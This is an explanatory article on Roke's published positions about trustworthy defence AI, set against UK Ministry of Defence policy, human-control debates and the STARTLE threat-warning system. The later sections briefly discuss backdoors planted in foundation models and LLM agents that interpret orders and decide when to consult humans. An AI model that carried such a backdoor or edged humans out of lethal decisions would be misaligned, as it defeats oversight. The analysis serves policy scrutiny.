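# Roke's public positions on assured, trustworthy and responsible AI for defence

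## Roke and the UK's policy on defence AI

Roke is a British engineering company that makes sensors, communications, electronic warfare equipment, cyber security tools and AI systems for defence, national security and industry. It dates its founding to 1956. The electronics firm Plessey set it up and ran it, mainly to research military communications. According to New Electronics' *Research excellence*, Siemens took a share in 1990 after acquiring Plessey, then sold Roke to Chemring Group in 2010. Chemring, a British defence and technology company, now owns all of Roke.

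In a September 2023 article, *How the UK Government can evolve to embrace artificial intelligence (AI) ethically*, Roke said it employed 1,000 people. Its defence page, *A Mission Partner to Defence Clients*, lists customers including the Ministry of Defence, the Army's headquarters, Strategic Command and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm. Roke uses "mission partner" to mean a supplier that works inside its military customer's organisation and knows what the customer is trying to achieve and how much risk the customer will accept. Roke sells its own products and also integrates other firms' equipment into one system.

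Roke's public writing on AI runs from 2023 to 2026. In 2023 the company published articles and white papers, one of which describes the Sensorium, an imagined command environment where people supervise robots and software agents. In 2025 it published more articles and reissued a paper on "squads", its word for mixed teams of robots, software and people. Its chief technology officer made a statement in 2026. Most of these texts are short, and Roke wrote them for customers.

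Roke's publications are good evidence of what it argues, weaker evidence of what it has built, and very little evidence of how well any of it works. In its company timeline, *History & Heritage*, Roke describes ZODIAC, a network it has developed with the Army since 2021 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, as "already proven in large-scale exercises", but it names no exercise and gives no result. In a case study, *Digital Superiority* (2025), it promises customers faster insight into their data than their competitors get, again without a measurement. These claims may well be true, but readers can't check them. Roke also has an interest in its own arguments, since it sells careful engineering and gains when customers decide that AI needs it. This interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but they need testing against something Roke didn't write. The obvious choice is the Ministry of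 Defence's own policy, which Roke cites in its 2023 article.

### Assurance, explainability and the loop

Assurance means producing evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe, secure and fit for its purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) adds that assurance requires organising this evidence into a logical argument, so that a decision-maker can see how much confidence it supports. Poor assurance can lead forces to field a system before it is safe, or to hold back a good one for too long.

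Explainability is the degree to which a person can see why a system gave a particular output. It differs from accuracy, since an image classifier can be right 98% of the time and still give its operator no idea why it mistook a tractor for a tank.

The other two terms describe a person's role in a machine's action. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. For example, a ship's gun tracks an incoming missile but waits for the operator to press a button before firing. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. This safeguard depends on the operator having enough time to step in, and there is no real chance of that if the whole engagement lasts two seconds.

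### The 2022 strategy and its five principles

The ministry published its AI strategy on 15 June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The vision in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is to be, in AI, the most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation in the world for its size. It has four objectives:

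- make the ministry "AI ready", through skills, data and digital infrastructure;
- adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage;
- strengthen the UK's defence and security AI industry;
- shape global AI development to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The ministry expected four outcomes from adopting AI: decision advantage, efficiency, new capabilities and empowerment of the whole force, which includes civilian staff as well as troops. In an early trial, during Exercise Spring Storm in May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning engine to process data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry said the engine cut planning time significantly and produced results as good as the human team's or better.

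The strategy also sets out a five-step scale of autonomy, from equipment that a person operates to "highly autonomous" systems that make independent decisions within goals people have set. The ministry did not set one correct level of autonomy. It split responsibility for AI between head office, which sets policy, and the individual parts of defence, which each pursue the AI most relevant to them.

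The companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles that apply to everything from office software to weapons. In November 2024 the ministry turned them into requirements in a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Both documents are rather abstract, so it helps to apply them to an imaginary program that picks out military vehicles in drone video. JSP 936 covers this sort of object detection.

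Under *human-centricity*, the team must assess the program's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. JSP 936 requires the team to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action. For the drone program, that means the people who live under the flight path as well as the analysts at the screens. The ministry sees a strong ethical case for using the program if it would spare civilians whom tired analysts would have missed.

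*Responsibility* means that identifiable humans answer for the outcomes and that somebody has defined how they exercise control. JSP 936 divides this responsibility among people at different stages. One person might answer for the correctness of the training footage and another for the decision to fly the program over a new region. An officer should refuse to accept the system unless satisfied that the available control matches the risk. Some of the responsibility may fall on companies that build or integrate the system, such as Roke.

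The *understanding* a person needs depends on their job. The analyst needs to know, for example, that the program does badly in snow, but doesn't need to know about the numerical weights inside it. The ministry conceded in 2022 that "black box" systems are hard to explain fully, and settled for auditing "either the systems or their outputs". In JSP 936 it accepted that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, in which case it has to rely on testing.

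*Bias and harm mitigation* requires those responsible to look for and reduce unintended bias and harm. A program trained mostly on footage from one country might mistake another country's farm trucks for military ones. Under JSP 936, someone must analyse the data, the learning algorithm and the model for such faults.

The fifth principle, *reliability*, also covers robustness and security. A reliable program performs acceptably in the conditions its designers planned for. A robust program responds sensibly outside those conditions, for instance by flagging a sandstorm instead of guessing. A secure program withstands an enemy who tampers with its data or paints vehicles to fool it. Teams must tell the person who owns the risk about any known weakness they can't remove.

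### Human involvement in weapons

The 2022 policy on AI in weapons is careful and, on a close reading, fairly permissive. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapon systems, but it insists on "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry says this could mean that a person supervises the weapon while it operates, or that people control it by setting its "operational parameters" in advance. In an annex, the ministry adds that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, and that it opposes systems that would work without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

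Under control through parameters, unlike control in or on the loop, a person decides beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may act, and may then have no part in the individual shot. The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than anyone could react. It's a good example, because the target is a missile, the area is small and the alternative is probably losing the ship. But the term could also describe a drone with orders to attack any armoured vehicle in a province for a week. The two cases differ in how tight the parameters are, which the ministry leaves to case-by-case judgement and to the legal review that every new weapon must pass.

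The Ministry of Defence's default approach to AI in general is human-machine teaming, which means dividing a task so that people and machines each do the part they do better. The ministry also denies that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable". Its AI Ethics Advisory Panel helped draft the five principles but had no part in the policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety.

### An early outside assessment

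A week after publication, seven researchers, including Whittlestone and Cooke, responded in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, and two research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They had commented on drafts and worked with the ministry on related questions, so they were not wholly independent. They welcomed the promise of rigorous testing and the acknowledgement that military AI might bring extreme, even existential, risks.

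Whittlestone and colleagues' doubts were mostly about whether the ministry could deliver. The ministry repeatedly said it would apply its existing safety regimes to AI, but they thought those regimes would often be insufficient for modern systems. They also saw a tension between adopting AI "at pace" and developing new ways to assure it. They asked the ministry to recruit specialists in AI safety and ethics and to set up a panel on extreme risks. They also recommended a risk management model common in the private sector, in which separate groups own a risk, oversee it and check it independently.

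The sharpest disagreement is over whether to set limits in advance. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted some red lines. The ministry had argued in the 2022 policy that safety comes from good process in design and use, and that early limits would be arbitrary and soon out of date. As an analogy, it said that nobody planning a major system begins by asking whether electricity will be safe to use in it. The argument has some merit against banning a technique, since such a ban can become outdated. It is weaker against banning a *use*, as the ministry's own statement on fully autonomous weapons does, because that red line is not obviously out of date.

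### JSP 936 and the state of assurance in 2025

JSP 936 maintained the ministry's position in that argument. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry thought it much more likely than not that a team could deliver any given concept responsibly. It also strengthened its wording, making "meaningful human control" the basis of the policy.

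The directive requires more senior approval for riskier uses of AI, rather than setting red lines. A team rates the ethical risk of each use by likelihood and impact. Minor and moderate risks stay with the part of defence concerned, such as the Army. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the investment approvals committee. Severe or critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. An optimistic view of the safeguards therefore lowers the rating, and can mean that someone less senior reviews the risk.

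Each major organisation within defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Suppliers' obligations are less direct. The directive binds ministry staff, while the ministry and its suppliers "should" share responsibility for meeting it, a word the directive uses for good practice rather than compulsion. In effect, the pressure on suppliers comes through procurement. The lawyer Dean summarises this in *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, writing that suppliers have to demonstrate competence and provide assurance for their products, including where the data came from. The ministry acknowledged that the directive was an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

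The senior officers' first public report, *Laying the Groundwork*, appeared in October 2025. By then seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer. The ministry judged its practice of responsible AI to be at "a formative stage", and every officer named a shortage of qualified people as the main difficulty. Whittlestone and colleagues had warned of a similar problem three years earlier. The report is a generally upbeat self-assessment, so its admissions are more credible than its praise. They include inconsistent contract terms and uneven quality among suppliers. Some parts of defence also lack the maturity to act as "intelligent customers", able to tell a sound AI product from a poor one. A supplier that writes well about assurance has an advantage with customers who lack this ability, whether or not its product is good.

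### Faster adoption, 2025–2026

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 includes plans for a £1 billion "Digital Targeting Web", due to operate by 2027. techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review* describes it as using AI and software to integrate platforms and weapons across the services. ZODIAC, as Roke describes it, is a similar kind of network. The review also states that the UK's competitors are unlikely to keep to common ethical standards. The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) accepts that this may be true but argues that it does not justify the UK lowering its own standards.

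In June 2026 the defence secretary and the most senior officers and officials told all staff to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". It mentions neither the five principles nor JSP 936. It lists developing the ministry's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI" as an action, so it is unclear how much of the 2022 framework will remain.

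The government launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce at the same time. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* promises "strict policies and assurance processes" and a new expert advisory group. It also exempts the taskforce from "standard financial and procedural controls", without specifying which ones. If they include the investment approvals committee, the taskforce could bypass one of the bodies to which JSP 936 refers major ethical risks.

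The UK's work on military AI did not slow when Andy Burnham became prime minister. In August he signed an agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. They warn that investment at this speed may undermine the security it is meant to provide unless it is accompanied by mandatory testing and more openness.

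In November a freedom of information request showed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not breach JSP 936, although the directive requires any document made with AI to carry a statement to that effect. It exempts common office tools where the resulting material carries little risk, and makes the user responsible for checking the output. The directive leaves users to judge whether a defence policy paper counts as low-risk material.

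## Human-machine teaming and human control

The Ministry of Defence has made human-machine teaming its default approach to AI, but this doesn't settle how to divide the work between people and machines. Roke addresses that question mainly in four white papers on robots that search, watch and map. In them, Roke writes far more about reducing people's workload than about which decisions people must keep.

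### Four levels of collaboration

In Roke's *Empowering Human Robot Collaboration for Enhanced Situational Awareness*, from July 2023, the company sorts joint work into four levels:

- *Coexistence*: people and robots share a space but do separate tasks, as on a factory floor.
- *Coordinated*: they share a task or work together physically, as on an assembly line.
- *Cooperative*: they exchange information and adapt to each other, like rescuers and search robots in a disaster area.
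- *Teaming*: they take complementary roles and make "joint decisions", as in robot soccer or an aerial search.

Roke treats the levels as loose categories and expects real systems to mix them. It places its own CC1, a secure device for soldiers built on a Samsung phone, at the coordinated level. The system handles a soldier's observations as if they came from a sensor. Roke intends this to show respect for the soldier by giving their insight as much weight as the machine's data. It also makes the soldier one input among many, so there must be some way to resolve conflicts between a soldier's report and camera footage.

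The scale measures how closely people and robots work together, not who is in charge. A person monitoring robots from a control room is at the lowest level, coexistence, but may have the only stop button. Roke doesn't say what happens at the top level when people and robots disagree on a joint decision. Only the people can be held responsible for the outcome, at least under the 2022 policy's responsibility principle.

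### The Sensorium and its squads

Roke's *The Sensorium* (2023) describes a future command centre of the same name. Senior decision-makers give squads broad objectives and send them to a place or an area of cyberspace, without dictating individual actions. The squads work by themselves and report back. Software combines the reports, indicates how good each piece of information is, and looks for gaps and contradictions. For example, if two drones sent conflicting reports about whether a bridge was still standing, the software could notice and send a third drone, whereas in an ordinary headquarters a person would notice and ask for another flight.

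Roke describes the human role in its Sensorium concept as "supervision rather than direct control of sensors" and presents this as one of the concept's distinguishing features. It also plans to use language models to let people control the system in plain language. In 2023, Roke said the Sensorium was at an early stage and not yet a product.

Roke's *Squads vs Swarms* argues for giving a commander mixed teams instead of swarms. Members of a swarm are interchangeable and follow the same programmed behaviour, so a swarm is easy to enlarge, hard to stop by destroying a few members, and well suited to a job like searching a river.

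Roke's main example is a nuclear processing site after a natural disaster. A swarm could spread out and send back radiation readings, and would carry on if it lost a vehicle. A squad could do more. Aircraft would survey the damage from a safe distance, then wheeled vehicles would explore the damaged areas. Four-legged robots would take over where rubble blocked the wheels. Specialist vehicles would collect samples, perhaps helped by video from above, and radiation-hardened machines would work in the worst areas. Human controllers would give general direction, and Roke wants them to regard the squad as "a partner, rather than a tool".

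The example is convincing about equipment, since a machine that only measures radiation can't bring back a sample, but less convincing about control. As Roke acknowledges, an operator can keep a swarm within a fixed area and abort the mission, and may need little else. A swarm is also inherently resilient, whereas a squad's resilience has to be planned, because the squad can't collect samples if its only sampling vehicle breaks down. Roke thinks squads need more autonomy than swarms, partly to avoid overloading people. Giving every vehicle a pilot would require too much communication and wouldn't scale. Arguing for squads therefore also means arguing for delegating more to machines that are harder to predict. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence warns that an autonomous system's overall activity may be predictable even when its individual actions are not.

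Roke has built a small version in the grounds of Roke Manor, its Hampshire site. It includes commercial ground vehicles, modified remote-control cars, several types of drone, fixed cameras and electronic warfare equipment. Roke says it can demonstrate many squad concepts through the Sensorium, but it reports no trial comparing a squad with a swarm on the same task.

### A mission with sixty robots

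Roke's *Robots at Scale* (August 2023) gives the clearest account of the human role. In its near-future scenario, an operator with a pool of sixty robots of various types has to cover a large and probably dangerous area before a deadline, perhaps to find a survivor. The scenario describes a design rather than the results of a trial.

| Stage | The person | The machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readiness | Sees the state of all sixty robots in one view | Test themselves, flag faults and schedule their own charging |
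| Aims | Specifies what the mission is for | Suggest a few combinations of robots |
| Constraints | Rejects impractical options and adjusts one or two limits | Revise the options; after two rounds there are three good plans |
| Commitment | Has a maintainer fit any extra sensors, then commits to a plan | Receive squad objectives and a communications plan, then load themselves for deployment |
| Supervision | Watches the whole mission on one screen | Recharge from a "tanker" vehicle or return to base; cover for a robot that gets tangled and lost |

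The operator makes nearly all of their decisions before launch. Roke describes the machines handling the two problems that arise afterwards, a drained battery and a lost robot. This is sensible for a search, because an operator who has to deal with every flat battery has less time to look for the survivor.

The planner has a lot of influence because it chooses which plans the operator sees. There are about four quadrillion ways to pick twenty robots from sixty, and the operator sees a handful. The operator can reject a bad plan, but can't easily tell when a good one is missing. If the planner drops a slow option that would have covered the cellars, the operator may not know to ask for it.

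### Lost contact and lethal force

Roke expects communications to fail. Its design has robots communicate mostly with their neighbours, relay less urgent messages from robot to robot, and distribute decision-making so that losing one robot doesn't cripple the team. Roke also accepts that operators may never learn everything that happened to a robot while it was out of contact, and proposes a secure check of the robot's integrity after recovery.

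All of this keeps the mission going, but Roke doesn't say what a robot may do while nobody can reach it. In a search, carrying on is probably the right default, since the likely loss is a robot. But nobody can supervise the robots while the link is down, so the operator's earlier commitment to the plan is the only authority for what they do.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people can properly authorise an autonomous system's actions through a contract made beforehand. The contract would set out what the system may do in a future situation that moves too fast for real-time control, or very slowly. A committed plan could serve as such a contract if it specified the permitted actions and their limits. Roke mentions objectives, a communications plan and "any other data they need", which is much vaguer.

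If the sixty robots were instead looking for a missile launcher and some of them carried explosives, every stage in the table could run as before, but an error that would have delayed the original search by ten minutes might kill the driver of a fuel truck. When one robot covered for another, software would be passing an attack to a machine with different sensors and perhaps a worse view. At the commitment stage, it would also be unclear whether the operator had approved only a search or an attack on whatever the search found.

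Roke doesn't say in these papers who authorises the use of force. *Robots at Scale* has one general sentence about building in safeguards so that autonomous robots keep to legal and ethical standards. In the Sensorium paper, Roke says that intelligent sensors and "effectors", a term that includes weapons, need different levels of control, but doesn't specify them. The most suggestive passage is in the squads paper, where Roke describes the small explosive drones used in Ukraine, which need a controller, and then says "far more could be done with far less direct human control". Roke may mean only navigation. The papers are mostly about sensing, and the omission doesn't show that Roke would let a machine choose whom to kill.

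Another supplier, BAE Systems, has been more explicit. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) opens with a drone team that finds a target, chooses a route and a platform for the strike, and then stops because the next decision is someone else's to make. The story shows the customer where the machine's authority ends, although it is also marketing and doesn't prove anything about a product.

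### In the loop or on it

Roke twice uses "human in the loop" for something looser than an approval step. In the Sensorium paper, the phrase refers to a person whom the system has freed from controlling sensors. The sensors can move without that person's approval, so the person is on the loop for sensor control. In the squads paper, Roke applies the phrase to a squad member that asks for human help "where needed", and the machine decides when that is. A fixed rule, such as never entering a building without approval, applies however confident the robot is. But a robot asks for help only if it detects its own uncertainty, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. This arrangement is also closer to on the loop, and it is weaker still if nobody is watching between requests.

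Many others use the term this way. LASR's *Human in the Loop (HITL)*, from a British AI security laboratory, gives drivers overriding self-driving cars as an example of human judgement in the loop. In Chemring's *Squad Games*, Ash, a Roke innovation leader, is asked who has the final say and replies that it is a question of "human in the loop" versus "human on the loop". Ash adds that the human "still makes the key decisions" and gives charging as a simple task to hand over; most of the difficult cases fall between these two.

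This doesn't put Roke at odds with the 2022 policy, which leaves the type of human control to case-by-case judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that constant real-time supervision can be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance. An unarmed search squad with a person on the loop would probably satisfy the policy. JSP 936 requires more than the "on the loop" label, because the Ministry must have a statement of where human involvement occurs and who is ultimately accountable for every agreed context of use. If the context changes, somebody has to re-examine the control. A team that wanted to arm the sixty robots would therefore have to redo this part of the work, and would face the special attention given to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues more generally that people can control AI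 in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them.

The government's own language has also become ambiguous. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes a June 2026 Financial Times report that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said he always insisted on a human in the loop, but then indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances.

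### Does delegation strengthen judgement?

Roke's article *Collaboration in defence* (March 2025) is inconsistent about who makes decisions. The body says that automating data analysis and routine tasks will free people "for critical decision-making", while the summary says Roke's technology streamlines operations "by automating decision-making". The most likely explanation is careless summarising, but only the first statement leaves the decision with the commander. Roke's defence page also allows for machines making decisions, promising to get data to the right decision-maker, "human or machine".

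Roke's whole model depends on the argument that handing routine work to machines improves an operator's judgement. People have limited attention, and an operator who is steering cameras and checking batteries has little left for deciding whether a shape in the rubble is a person. Machines can do the routine work well enough, which gives the operator more time for such decisions.

This is surely right for battery charging. For other tasks, much depends on how the time saved is used. Roke's aim is scale, and if automation cuts the attention each robot needs by nine-tenths but the force then gives the operator ten times as many robots, the operator is as busy as before and knows less about each one. Roke publishes no measurements of operators' workload or of how well they decide. It also matters which tasks count as routine, because whoever does a tedious task like sorting sensor reports also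 shapes the decision that follows.

Balis and O'Neill (2022) write in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that AI can reduce people's mental load but can also control what they see without revealing what it left out. They argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is "no longer an adequate response" to worries about military AI. They ask whether a person who orders a strike based on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted has more agency than they would with a fully automatic system. A supervisor on the loop may know too little about the situation to do anything except stop the machine. Adding people doesn't reliably help. After a US Patriot missile system shot down a friendly aircraft, the military put humans back into part of the decision, and a Patriot later shot down another friendly aircraft.

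Balis and O'Neill want the armed forces to change how they train commanders and organise headquarters, rather than seek more control over the technology. They describe five kinds of trust (in the purpose, the data, the processing, the outputs and the organisation) that multiply, so if one is zero, the total is zero. The multiplication is more a metaphor than a finding, because they don't measure any of the five.

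Their conclusion conflicts with Roke's position less than it seems to, because they also favour teaming and say they aren't directly concerned with ethics or law. They show that human control isn't enough to make military AI trustworthy, but that doesn't mean forces can responsibly do without it. FS Club's *Trust In AI* records that Balis also works for QinetiQ, a defence contractor. Balis therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, as Roke does. Governments still advocate meaningful human control, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts forty-two states that did so in a joint statement of September 2025.

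### When software interprets the order

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) takes the worry about filtering further, arguing that some agents built on language models are incompatible with human control when they combine battlefield data or manage operations in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. These agents are programs in which the model plans steps, uses tools, checks the results and repeats until it reaches a goal.

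Take her example of a commander who believes there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Four features make the agent useful here, and each moves judgement away from people:

- *Initiative*: the agent chooses which sensors to use and when to consult a human.
- *Interpretation*: the language model works out what the order means. It also interprets any rule about consulting people, even one that programmers wrote in explicitly.
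- *Goal-directedness*: the agent breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, so it reworks the commander's intent along the way.
- *Memory*: past observations alter how the agent treats new ones. It may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, who then can't tell whether it knew more or made a mistake.

Davidovic's modest minimum for human control is that a person's judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened. How data was selected and combined often explains why a force hit one target and not another. If an AI agent selected and combined the data, she argues, human judgement is missing from the most important part of the explanation.

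She considers three replies. The first is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent, but she thinks this is too remote from the strike to explain it. The second is that people could supervise the agent in real time, but it would process so much so quickly that they would need another AI to follow it, and that AI would also have to interpret. The third is that a person could make the final decision. She objects to this by imagining a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence mostly explains why the suspect was wrongly charged.

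The analogy is good, but commanders have always relied on staff to filter information, so Davidovic's argument depends on a difference between human and machine filters. There is one on her own test, because a staff officer's selection is itself human judgement, and an inquiry can ask the officer to account for it. But her case is conceptual. She doesn't show that commanders with agents make worse decisions, and she says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice. She considers a ban unrealistic and would rather see better testing, limits on how remote human judgement can be, and some controls that no language model interprets.

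Her argument doesn't apply to the sixty-robot search, which isn't lethal. Nor does it obviously apply to Roke's existing surveillance software, which Roke says uses information theory to reduce uncertainty about the area it monitors. It comes closer to applying to the imagined Sensorium, whose software would find gaps in the data and send agents to fill them, with language models helping to turn plain speech into action. Further ahead, Roke imagines squads that learn over time. Roke is also moving into this kind of work. In January 2026 it announced a place on a £180 million Ministry of Defence framework for digital decision support (Roke, 2026), although this doesn't mean that anyone has ordered such an agent.

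Roke's texts support a partial reply. In the Sensorium, the commander sees an assessment of each piece of information and has options for improving it. This makes the analogy less damaging, because a prosecutor can similarly send the police back for more evidence. The picture also includes soldiers' observations alongside the machine's data, and these could expose a mistake. Roke also wants "understandable, explainable algorithms" for autonomy, which might provide the sort of control Davidovic has in mind if they governed the critical steps instead of a language model.

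The reply's weakness is that the system itself produces the quality ratings the commander sees, and the commander can't query a report the system never displayed. Roke also hasn't specified a step at which the machine must stop and wait for a human. Davidovic thinks a final human sign-off isn't enough, and Roke hasn't yet promised one in its papers.

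## Explainable systems and opaque foundation models

Roke's main example of an explainable algorithm is STARTLE, software that warns operators of threats. Roke modelled it on the conditioned fear response of mammals, which makes an animal freeze at a sound it has learned to associate with danger. Roke's views on AI that nobody can fully explain appear mostly in a 2023 article on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

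### How STARTLE works

A grazing animal puts little effort into watching for predators until something resembles one. STARTLE divides its work in a similar way. According to The Engineer's *Device helps autonomous vehicles avoid danger*, it combines an artificial neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with diagnostic expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have written down. Roke's *What is STARTLE®?* describes a threat detector and a threat analyser, presumably the neural network and the expert systems respectively. They work in sequence:

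1. The detector scans a continuous stream of sensor data for patterns it learned in training.
2. A match triggers the analyser, which tries to prove whether the threat is real.
3. If the analyser needs more evidence, STARTLE directs a sensor to collect it or requests extra processing.
4. The operator receives a warning and can check the reasoning behind it.

On a warship, for instance, the detector might flag a radar track that is low, fast and heading for the ship. A missile may be using its own radar to home in, so STARTLE could have the ship's electronic sensors search for its signal in that direction. The operator would then see that the warning is based on speed, height, course and an intercepted signal, and could check each against other displays.

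The second stage allows the first to be oversensitive. Mike Hook, a Roke consultant, told The Engineer that trying to prove each threat "is what drops the false alarm rate". But if the detector misses a missile, the analyser never starts, and the operator has no reasoning to check. STARTLE's explanations therefore help people reject false alarms much more than they help them find missed threats, which are usually the worse error in air defence.

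### Trials and sales

Roke launched STARTLE for autonomous vehicles in July 2012, after testing it in simulations of ground vehicles (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Roke Develops STARTLE Threat Monitoring System for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2012). Chemring then launched Perception, which applied the fear-response idea to computer networks (Chemring, 2014). In 2016 the outsourcing company Serco bought Perception for its operations in the UK, the United States, the Middle East and Australia. Serco's head of information security said Perception had found malware and suspicious data movements that existing tools had missed. This account is from a customer, but it was published in the supplier's press release, which gives no detection or false alarm rates (Chemring Technology Solutions, *Serco Invests in Cyber Security Technology for Global Network*, 2016). Spain's Guardia Civil also bought Perception,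 after an evaluation that *Guardia Civil invests in Perception Cyber Security* (Data Centre Solutions) calls successful. Perception's distributor in Spain took part in that evaluation.

The naval work began with a £1 million investment by the defence laboratory Dstl, according to Tech Monitor. When the third phase started, Roke (2016) said the first two had successfully applied the techniques to real data, but again gave no figures. In May 2021 Dstl tried STARTLE on HMS Lancaster and HMS Dragon during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland with live supersonic missiles. STARTLE raised alerts while Sycoiea, a program from the IT company CGI, recommended which weapon to use.

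The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) quotes a sailor on HMS Lancaster who identified threats "more quickly than usual". That is one person's impression, and because both programs were running, nobody can tell how much STARTLE contributed. Five days before the exercise ended, the government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, already stated as fact that the AI improves early detection and speeds up engagements. Scott's *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* reports that Dstl was there to evaluate performance and gather live data, so measurements probably exist, but the public accounts contain none. Before the trial, Roke said the lessons would support "the development of a deployable capability", which suggests STARTLE was not yet in naval service.

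None of these accounts describes a sailor checking STARTLE's reasoning, which might be hard to do in time. A ship's radar can first detect a sea-skimming missile at roughly 30 kilometres, and a missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers that distance in about 45 seconds. An operator could glance at a few pieces of evidence in that time but couldn't follow a long argument.

### Inspectable reasoning and explanations added afterwards

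When written rules produce a warning, a person can read the rules to see the actual reason for it. Many explanation tools, including the common LIME and SHAP, instead work from the outside on a model that nobody can read. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP calculates how much each feature of the input contributed to the output.

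Suppose a network monitor gives a login a threat score of 0.2 for a failed password alone, 0.4 for an unknown username alone, and 0.9 for both. The failed password adds 0.2 if it is counted first and 0.5 if it is counted second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.35. The username gets 0.55 by the same method. These shares add up to 0.9, but they don't show that the two clues together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, or how the monitor combined them. A language model's written rationale may be even further from the computation that produced the output, because nothing forces the two to match.

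Inspectable reasoning can also be wrong. An expert's rules might be clear but fail to cover a new type of missile, although a reader would have a chance of noticing the gap. It is unclear how far STARTLE's reasoning can be inspected, because Roke has published neither its rules nor a sample explanation. Roke calls Perception a previous version of STARTLE, but Chemring Technology Solutions advertised Perception as having no rigid "rules-based" architecture. That may only mean that Perception didn't match traffic against a list of known attacks.

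### The 2023 article on foundation models

Roke's *Understanding Foundation Models* appeared on 31 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Roke warned that many models confidently give plausible but wrong answers to questions outside their usual domain, with no indication of uncertainty. As a test, Roke asked a chatbot to explain STARTLE. The chatbot correctly answered that STARTLE uses machine learning and can protect networks, but it focused on insider threats and left out what Roke considers the core, the "biologically-inspired explainable algorithm".

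One question to one chatbot is only an anecdote. Chemring Technology Solutions (2016) had promoted Perception partly as a way to catch malicious insiders, so the chatbot may have been repeating old marketing. If so, the example suits Roke's purpose well, because a half-right answer is harder to catch than nonsense, and a reader who didn't already know the product would have had no reason to doubt it.

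Roke then argues both sides of whether foundation models make assurance easier. If several military teams adapt the same base model, assessors could examine the base once in depth, then check only what each team had changed, which would save a lot of repeated work. But any flaw in the base would pass to every team's system. Roke notes that methods already exist for planting undetectable backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, and that they can target single data points. If nobody is clear about how the base works, the assurance of everything built on it is also unclear.

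The value of assuring a base model depends largely on how much of that assurance still holds after adaptation. A thorough test of the base for hidden backdoors would be useful to all ten teams, but it wouldn't show whether one team's version can recognise a tank in snow. Further training can also change behaviour that the assessors had approved. Assuring the base therefore saves work for some properties and almost none for others, and Roke doesn't say which are which.

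Roke proposes managing models like any other product. Their owners would assess them continually for bias and vulnerabilities, patch them according to urgency, and release new versions quickly. Roke wants investment in "MLOps", the management of machine-learned models in development and use, so that security checks run automatically and assessors can compare models using repeatable, quantitative tests.

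This is sensible, but a patch doesn't spread as easily as a flaw. After someone fixes the base model, each of the ten teams has to adapt and retest the new version, and a ship at sea might run the old one for months. Finding the fault is also harder than in ordinary software, where an engineer can often point to the bad line of code. The article's closing summary includes a promise to ensure "trustworthy" sovereign AI, which is a stronger claim than the preceding argument makes.

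### What has changed since

The chatbot test is now outdated. Current chatbots can look up Roke's product page before they answer, so a wrong answer from 2023 is weak evidence about them. The argument about shared base models is still much more relevant because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

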